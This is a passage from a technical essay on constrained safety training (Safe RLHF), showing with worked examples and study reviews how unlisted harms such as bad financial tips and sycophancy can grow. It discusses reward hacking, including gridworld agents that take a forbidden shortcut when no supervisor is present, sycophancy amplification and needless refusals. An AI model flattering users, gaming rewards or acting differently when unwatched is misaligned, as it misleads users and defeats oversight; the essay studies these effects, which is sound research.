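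Chittepu and colleagues show that the average cost also falls as λ rises, at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by β, so raising λ has less effect as the answers' costs become more similar. Because the average never rises with λ, a response whose probability has started to fall will not recover. An unlisted harm can become more likely until the average has fallen to its own cost, after which it becomes less likely. It keeps becoming more likely for as long as λ rises only if no other answer to the prompt has a lower cost.

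The effect of tightening the constraint thus depends heavily on what the cost model has learned. If it learned to recognize harm in general, it should assign the stock tip a higher cost than the average answer, and a tighter constraint will make the tip less likely. If annotators repeatedly labeled such tips safe, the model may assign the tip a low cost, and tightening may make it more likely.

### A worked example

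Let β be 1, and suppose that the three answers to the pension question are the only ones.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance fraud (listed harm) | 0.5 | 1 | +1 |
| One volatile stock (unlisted harm) | 0.1 | 1 | −1 |
| Honest explanation (harmless) | 0.4 | 0 | −1 |

Without a constraint, λ is zero and each reference probability is multiplied by the exponential of the reward. The results are 1.359 for fraud, 0.272 for the stock tip and 0.400 for the explanation. Dividing by their sum, 2.031, gives probabilities of about 67%, 13% and 20%.

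The average cost is then 0.34. To bring it down to 0, the policy must give the fraud answer half the time, because the other two answers each have a cost of −1. The stock tip and the explanation share the other half in the same ratio as before, 0.272 to 0.400, so they get 20% and 30%.

| Threshold on average cost | λ | Listed harm | Unlisted harm | Harmless | All harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 66.9% | 13.4% | 19.7% | 80.3% |
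| 0 | 0.35 | 50.0% | 20.2% | 29.8% | 70.2% |
| −0.8 | 1.45 | 10.0% | 36.4% | 53.6% | 46.4% |

The tighter threshold cuts harmful answers from 80% to 46% of the total, as its designers want. But the stock tip becomes almost three times as common, and it overtakes fraud as the more frequent harm once λ passes 0.80. With these numbers, total damage rises only if a stock tip does at least two and a half times as much damage as instructions for fraud.

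This kind of growth also has a limit. However far developers tighten the threshold, the stock tip's probability can't exceed 40%, its share once the fraud answer has disappeared. In general, if a listed harm has probability p on some prompt and all the other answers have the same cost, removing it multiplies the probability of each other answer by 1/(1 − p). The factor is about 3 for p = 0.67 but only 1.05 for p = 0.05. So an unlisted harm's probability can increase most on prompts where the model often gives listed harms. Dai and colleagues started from such a model, but by their third round listed harms had become rare, which left much less probability to redistribute.

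### Changing the costs

Changing the costs greatly changes how a tighter constraint affects the unlisted harm. Each version in the next table has the same reference probabilities and rewards, and fraud still has a cost of +1, so they all start from 67%, 13% and 20%.

| Cost of stock tip | Cost of explanation | Threshold | Listed harm | Unlisted harm | Harmless | All harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
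| +0.5 | −1 | −0.8 | 7.2% | 3.7% | 89.1% | 10.9% |
| −1 | −4 | −1 | 51.4% | 14.3% | 34.3% | 65.7% |
| −1 | −4 | −3 | 14.5% | 9.2% | 76.3% | 23.7% |
| −4 | −1 | −3 | 11.7% | 74.5% | 13.8% | 86.2% |

In the first row, the cost model scores the stock tip as harmful, though less so than fraud. The average cost without a constraint is 0.54, barely above the tip's own cost of 0.5. As the constraint tightens, the tip's probability therefore rises negligibly and then falls, reaching 12% at a threshold of 0 and 4% at −0.8. Some generalization from listed harms is thus enough to reverse the first example's result, even if the cost model underrates the unlisted harm.

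For the middle rows, suppose annotators labeled both answers safe but consistently ranked the stock tip as more harmful, so that the tip has a cost of −1 and the explanation −4. Without a constraint, the average cost is −0.25, which already meets a threshold of 0. As developers tighten the threshold, the tip's share of answers rises to a peak of 14% when the average cost reaches −1, then falls to 9% at a threshold of −3. The tip becomes rarer than it was without a constraint only when the threshold is below about −1.8. A moderately strict threshold can therefore make an unlisted harm more likely than either a loose or a very strict one would.

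In the last row, the explanation has a higher learned cost than the tip. A cost model that reacts to alarming words could produce this ordering. As the constraint tightens, total harm falls from 80% to 78%, then rises to 86% at a threshold of −3, even though the learned cost has improved by almost three points.

Some of the stricter methods would remove the protection in the middle rows. One is rectified policy optimization (RePO), from *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. RePO counts every cost below zero as zero, which discards all the information in the rankings about answers labeled safe. The tip at −1 and the explanation at −4 would therefore be tied. If RePO reduced fraud to the same 14.5%, the tip would rise to 35% instead of falling to 9%.

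### Redistribution and the exploitation of errors

In the first example, the policy learns no new behavior; training redistributes probability among answers the reference model already gave. The reference model gave the stock tip one time in ten, and the tip becomes more likely because a competing answer becomes less likely. The cost model may have made no mistake relative to its labels, since annotators who followed the list would have called the tip safe.

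Exploiting errors is a different process, and Liu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a guard against it. RePO's designers mention an extreme case in which meaningless text can earn better scores from both the reward model and the cost model. The reference model would hardly ever write such text, so the model has to learn to produce it during training.

At the exact optimum, a small score advantage can make a rare answer dominant. With β = 0.1, the value used in Safe RLHF, one extra point of net score multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An answer that the reference model gives once in 10,000 tries would then appear 69% of the time if every other answer scored one point lower. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example in which β = 0.001 and a reward gap of 0.1 makes one response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely before.

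Training can reinforce an answer only after the policy has produced it. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the policy generated about six responses to each prompt. An answer with a probability of one in 10,000 would almost certainly not have appeared, while one with a probability of one in ten had nearly an even chance. Redistribution therefore starts much more easily than exploitation. Exploitation becomes more likely when the same flaw works on many prompts, as an unusually cheerful tone might, because training can then strengthen it gradually.

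New labels also reduce exploitation more than redistribution. If the policy has learned to describe fraud in words that get a low cost, annotators using the same list will mark those answers unsafe, and the next cost model can correct the error. But they will mark the stock tip safe again, because the list doesn't cover the harm it does.

We can't tell from a falling average cost which process is at work, or whether harm has fallen at all. Chittepu and colleagues had a frozen language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest R − λC. Raising λ lowered the learned cost, but the harmlessness ratings from GPT-4o-mini, which served as judge, hardly changed. The researchers think the judge merged helpfulness and harmlessness into a single impression of quality, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scores. The same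 pattern could appear if harms with a low learned cost replaced harms with a high one, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

### How real training differs from the formula

The formula omits Safe RLHF's division by 1 + λ, which Safe RLHF-V keeps. With the division, a response becomes more likely as λ rises if its R + C is below the policy's average. An unlisted harm that is likely because of its high reward therefore loses some of that advantage as λ rises. In the first example, the stock tip peaks at 19% instead of reaching 36%, and the average cost cannot fall below −0.76 at any λ.

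The example also uses a β of 1, which makes reward differences matter much less than the 0.1 that Dai and colleagues used. With β = 0.1, the one-point difference in reward between the stock tip and the explanation is overwhelming. At the exact optimum, a threshold of −0.8 would then raise the tip's share of answers from 17% to 90%, with or without the division, and nearly every answer would still be harmful.

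No trained model gets that close to the optimum, so how far the formula can be trusted is partly an empirical question. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 128 answers from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts and used the formula to predict how much safer the model would become at different values of λ. They then fine-tuned models at those values, and the average learned safety scores matched the predictions well. This is good evidence that the formula predicts averages, but weaker evidence about any one uncommon type of answer, whose frequency could differ greatly from the prediction without changing the average much.

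Huang and colleagues also note that alternating updates to the policy and λ, as in Safe RLHF, need not settle at the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a further problem with small or restricted models, using very simple language models that choose each token by looking only at the previous one. Training with a KL penalty made almost all their outputs valid but destroyed their variety, and left them further from the intended distribution than other models of the same type could get. In such a case, two answers with equal scores might not keep their relative odds, and one could crowd out the other.

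A larger simplification is that the formula lets the probability of each answer change independently. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so training it against insurance fraud may also make its answers about investments more cautious. Del Pinal and colleagues observed this kind of carryover. It works against redistribution and could outweigh it, especially when the unlisted harm resembles a listed one.

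Safe RLHF also uses one λ for all prompts, while the growth condition depends on each prompt's average cost. Suppose that answers about weapons violate the constraint and raise λ from 0 to 0.5. On an unrelated prompt, a user asks for an opinion on a business plan. The policy is equally likely to flatter the user, at a cost of −4, or to answer candidly, at a cost of −3, and the rewards are equal. Neither answer violates the constraint, but the undivided formula raises the probability of flattery from 50% to 62% with β = 1, and to 99% with β = 0.1. If the costs were swapped, the probability would fall by the same amount. How often the model flatters people about their business plans would therefore depend partly on how often other users ask about weapons.

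Finally, the formula describes one round with fixed scores, whereas Safe RLHF repeats the process with a new reference model each time, so the effects of reward and cost accumulate. If the policy from the first example at a threshold of −0.8 became the reference model for a second round with the same scores and threshold, the stock tip would rise from 36% to 58%, and total harm would go back up from 46% to 68%.

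The scores change, however, because each new round brings red-teaming, new labels and new rankings. If annotators consistently rank the stock tip below the honest explanation, the next cost model can widen the gap between their scores, and a strict threshold will then make the tip rarer.

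## What tests of trained models show about unlisted harms

The formula predicts that an unlisted harm can grow or shrink under a tighter constraint, depending on its learned cost. Researchers have to count the harm in trained models to find out which happens in practice. In the best-known count, reported in Safe RLHF, the share of harmful answers fell over three rounds from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for Beaver-v3.

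### What the fall from 53.08% to 2.45% measures

Dai and colleagues knew of no test that covered both helpfulness and safety, so they built their own set of prompts. They wrote some for each of the 14 harm categories, took others from public datasets kept out of training, and added a tenth of the prompts from each round of red-teaming. Annotators then marked the models' answers safe or unsafe, presumably by the same 14-category rule used for the training data.

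This is strong evidence that listed harms became rare, especially since the red-teaming prompts were designed to make the model fail. People who compared answers in pairs also preferred Beaver-v3 to Alpaca-7B. Their choices gave it a lead of 238 Elo points for harmlessness and 364 for helpfulness, which correspond to winning about 80% and 89% of comparisons under the usual Elo formula.

The evaluation can't detect a harm that its rule counts as safe. Answers marked safe rose from 46.92% of the total to 97.55%. If one in ten of the answers marked safe flattered the user or contained an ordinary falsehood, both before and after training, these flawed answers would have grown from 4.7% to 9.8% of all answers. Such flaws could also have become rarer without changing the 97.55% figure.

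Even a direct count of flattery in Alpaca-7B and Beaver-v3 would not show what caused any difference between them. Training for helpfulness alone might make flattery more common, and the constraint might then add to that increase or reduce it. Beaver-v3 was trained with both, so comparing it with Alpaca-7B can only measure their combined effect. Separating the two effects requires a control model trained on the same reward without the constraint.

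### Outside tests of constrained models

*Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (Tran, Wachi and colleagues, 2025) tested the three Beaver models on a wider range of harms. It used 68 prompts from each of the 66 categories in SALAD-Bench, a public collection of harmful requests, for a total of 4,488. A classifier, MD-Judge, marked each answer safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of safe answers in three broader groups of categories.

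| Kind of harm | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | 63.7% | 99.5% |
| Unfair representation | 60.3% | 98.3% |
| Adult content | 29.9% | 62.3% |

The result for misconceptions is encouraging because the BeaverTails list covers falsehoods only where they concern ethics, law or safety. But SALAD-Bench consists of requests meant to provoke harmful answers, and a model can pass by refusing to spread a false belief. Refusing does not help someone who asks an honest question, such as the one about January 6.

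Listing a harm evidently doesn't guarantee that training removes it. Adult content is on the list, yet more than a third of Beaver-v3's answers in that group were still unsafe. Tran and colleagues found no obvious cause in the data, where examples of adult content were neither scarce nor unusually poor. Only Beaver-v2 was adequately safe in every group, and it was less helpful than Alpaca-7B.

An average over all categories would have hidden this weakness. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and describe a broader version of the problem, in which a safety score can improve while the property it is meant to measure remains uncertain. They recommend reporting different kinds of evidence separately instead of combining them into one score.

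Another retest suggests that a learned cost model can overstate safety. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* reports that a public Beaver cost model classed 90.58% of a Safe RLHF model's answers as safe, up from 43.99% for Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 rated only 51.16% of the Safe RLHF model's answers as safe, up from 23.74% for Alpaca-7B. The two evaluations used mostly different prompts, so differences in standards don't explain the whole gap. GPT-4 may have rated some answers as unsafe because of unlisted harms, but the results aren't broken down by type of harm.

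No published study appears to compare a Beaver model, or a later cost-constrained model, with an unconstrained control on truthfulness, social bias or sycophancy. Some researchers have trained such controls. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji and colleagues compared their constrained models with models trained only for helpfulness, but they used safety benchmarks. In *BeaverTails*, Ji and colleagues included models trained without a separate cost and had GPT-4 compare their answers with Alpaca-7B's. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which introduces the later constrained method SACPO, reports helpfulness and safety relative to the starting model.

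### A side effect of stronger safety training

Tran and colleagues isolated the safety step's contribution to one side effect, needless refusal. They used SACPO, which trains a model for helpfulness first and then for safety. The helpful model becomes the reference model in the second step, and β/λ sets the strength of the KL penalty. They kept the helpful model fixed and varied β/λ. A smaller value puts more weight on safety, much as a tighter constraint does.

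Smaller values of β/λ made answers about adult content safer but often less helpful, and very small ones sometimes produced garbled text. The model also began to refuse harmless requests. To test whether these refusals depended on the subject, the researchers fed the model 500 sequences of random words and compared its next-token probabilities before and after safety training. Words that typically open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", had become much more likely even after nonsense, and the effect grew as β/λ fell.

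Tran and colleagues attribute the model's general shift toward refusal after safety training to overfitting on a dataset that covers a limited range of topics. Ideally, the training would not change answers on subjects outside its data. Removing nearly 2,000 examples that began with refusal words didn't prevent the shift. Subtracting the measured shift during generation raised the model's win rate against Alpaca-7B on helpfulness from 59% to 67%, with little change in safety.

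This is direct evidence that stronger safety training can worsen something no harm category covers. Flattery and false statements would not necessarily increase too. The probability that training removes from listed harms may go largely to refusals, and a model that refuses more often has fewer chances to praise a bad business plan.

Tran and colleagues also removed 577 of 26,872 training pairs, about 2%, in which MD-Judge rated the supposedly safer answer as clearly less safe. A model trained on the remaining pairs with the same settings was significantly safer on adult content. If so few pairs can change the outcome for a listed harm, consistently labeling an unlisted harm as safe could plausibly have a large effect too.

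### Truthfulness, bias and privacy without a constraint

There is more evidence about ordinary preference training. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 examples from a general dataset of helpful and harmless answers. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then applied PPO or DPO. They tested the models before training, after fine-tuning and after PPO or DPO, so the results show which stage caused each change.

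| Property | Test | Average change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Recognizing 983 wrong actions as wrong | 31% better | Fine-tuning, then further gains from PPO and DPO |
| Truthfulness | 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions | 25% worse | Fine-tuning |
| Stereotypical bias | Agreeing with 1,152 biased statements | 150% worse | Fine-tuning |
| Privacy | Revealing information the user had asked it to protect | 12% worse | PPO and DPO |
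| Toxicity | Continuing sentences likely to draw offensive text | No clear change | None |

These are relative changes. In the ethics test, for example, the share of wrong actions that the models failed to recognize fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. Bias changed the most in absolute terms, with agreement rising from under 40% of the statements to over 80%. Li and colleagues suspect that the models had mainly become more willing to agree with whatever a user asserts, rather than more prejudiced, which would mean that the bias test partly measures sycophancy.

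A model can become better at one kind of ethical judgment while becoming less truthful and more agreeable. But much of this is only indirectly relevant to Safe RLHF, which starts from Alpaca-7B, a model that has already been fine-tuned. Any loss of truthfulness from that fine-tuning would be present before Safe RLHF begins. Only the privacy result comes mainly from the stage that Safe RLHF modifies, and privacy violation is on both of Safe RLHF's text lists.

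Li and colleagues also used no cost model or constraint. Their results make it plausible that preference training alone can worsen an unmeasured harm, but they can't show how adding a constraint would change that effect.

### When preference training increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a learned reward makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Take one prompt that expresses such a belief, and let p be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(R/β) among the agreeing answers and m₀ the average among those that don't agree. At the exact optimum, training changes the share of agreeing answers by

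p(1 − p) · ( m₁ − m₀ ) / Z, where Z = p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀.

Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. The factor p(1 − p) makes the change small if the reference model nearly always agrees with the user or nearly always corrects them. Suppose 30% of answers agree with the user and get a reward of 1, while the rest correct the user and get 0. With β = 1, the share of answers that agree rises to 54%.

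Under a strong KL penalty, comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough. With a weaker penalty, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of −1 and the tenth has +4, while every correction has 0. Agreeing answers then average −0.5, which is lower than the reward for a correction. At β = 10, m₁ is 0.96 and sycophancy falls slightly, but at β = 1, m₁ is 5.8 and sycophancy rises sharply.

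The rewards come from annotators' choices. If the choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward favors agreement when the average log odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correction are positive. A majority for agreement isn't enough. If annotators chose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine kinds of pair but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the strong rejection would outweigh the nine mild preferences.

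Shapira and colleagues then measured how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, and for each question generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements received a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the prompts.

They used these scores to predict the effect of having the reward model pick the best of several answers from an ordinary chat model. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less common on the others. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the version before PPO. These results are good evidence that a reward can increase sycophancy, but neither experiment included a constraint.

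The same formula applies with a constraint if R − λC replaces R. In the example where agreement rises from 30% to 54%, suppose that agreeing answers have a cost of −2 and corrections a cost of −1, perhaps because corrections contain more alarming words. At λ = 0.5, agreement rises to 66% instead of 54%. If the two costs are swapped, agreement rises only to 41%, so the constraint cancels about half of the increase caused by the reward.

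Researchers could find out which case is more realistic without training a new policy. The Beaver reward and cost models are public, so both could score the same 64 endorsements and 64 corrections for each question. If the cost model usually gave endorsements a lower cost than corrections, a tighter constraint would probably increase sycophancy.

A constraint can also target sycophancy itself. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the trained policy that stops agreement from rising above its starting level. It amounts to subtracting a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer,

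λ* = β · log( m₁ / m₀ ),

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the example, the penalty is one point and returns agreement to 30%. Mathematically, this is close to Safe RLHF with an agreement detector in place of the cost model. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model this way, and they warn that a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

### Observed reward and hidden safety in gridworlds

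For most chat models, nobody has an exact measure of the harm that training leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) avoids this problem by using gridworlds, small puzzles in which an agent moves from square to square. In some, the agent trains on an *observed* reward while the researchers track a *hidden* score that measures what they want.

In one puzzle, the agent is penalized for taking a shortcut only while a supervisor is present, although it is always supposed to avoid the shortcut. Another is a boat race that rewards the agent for crossing certain squares, so it can earn points by moving back and forth instead of completing laps. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. The table gives approximate scores for the larger models.

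| Puzzle and model size | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
| Absent supervisor, 14 billion (training unfinished) | 40 | 25 |
| Boat race, 7 and 14 billion | 22 | 0 |

Before training, all the models did poorly on both measures and showed no such gap, so training on the incomplete reward created the gap. The hidden score didn't necessarily get worse, because a model that starts near the bottom can improve on both measures but improve faster on the one used in training.

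Like an incomplete harm list, the penalty in the supervisor puzzle covers some instances of a bad action and omits others. But Çağatan and Zhao didn't train a version without any penalty, so we can't tell whether punishing the shortcut under supervision made unsupervised shortcuts more common, or whether the agent would have taken them anyway for the reward.

The agents' difficulty also differs from a chat model's. The agents settled on an easy source of reward before they had found the safe route, and neither longer memories nor prompts that encouraged exploration fixed this. By contrast, Alpaca-7B already gives some honest, harmless answers, which Safe RLHF can reinforce from the start.

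### An experiment that would isolate the constraint

Researchers could answer part of the question with models that Dai and colleagues have already trained. Seven of their runs used the same reward but different fixed weights on cost, the smallest of which, 0.01, amounts to almost no constraint. They scored the resulting models only for helpfulness and harmlessness. Counting flattery and false statements in the responses of models like these would show whether either becomes more common as the weight on cost rises.

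To learn how much the list itself matters, researchers would have to remove a harm from it. If that harm were privacy violation, they would need two of the cost models from the held-out test. One would be fitted to the original labels, and the other to labels that mark answers safe when privacy violation is their only harm, with the rankings adjusted to match.

Prompts that ask for private information would stay in the training set so that the policy could still produce privacy violations. Every run would use the same starting model, reward model and KL penalty. The researchers would train some policies on the reward alone and others with each cost model at several thresholds, then count privacy violations. The results in the table are invented for illustration.

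| Training | Privacy violations, original labels | Privacy violations, category removed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 20% |
| Reward only | 26% | 26% |
| Threshold of 0 | 12% | 28% |
| Threshold of −3 | 3% | 32% |

In this example, helpfulness training raises the privacy violation rate by 6 percentage points. The strict constraint raises it by another 6 when the privacy category is removed, but prevents nearly all violations when the original labels are used. If the rate in the last column instead fell from 26% to 15% as the threshold tightened, avoidance learned from the other 13 categories would have outweighed any shift toward privacy violations.

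A threshold of −3 may not be equally strict for two cost models, so the researchers should also compare policies that produce the other 13 harms equally often. Safe RLHF divides the score by 1 + λ, so a larger λ also weakens the reward. Some runs should therefore reduce the reward by the same factor without adding any cost, or the researchers could use the undivided score, R − λC, in every run.

The people who count privacy violations should use a separate definition and not know which model wrote each answer. A classifier trained on the altered labels would miss the harm under study. The researchers should also record refusals to identify a policy that refuses everything.

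A test would need about 900 answers per policy to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 26% from one of 32%. Results also vary between training runs, so each setting needs several runs. Three runs of the reward-only policy, plus three at each of three thresholds for each of the two cost models, would make 21. Since a full round of Safe RLHF took 10 to 20 hours of computation, 21 runs would take roughly 200 to 400 hours.

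Repeating the experiment with controversial topics would be a useful check, because requests for private information resemble other forbidden requests. An innocent question about a controversial topic can lead to a one-sided answer, which is closer to how flattery and bad financial advice arise.
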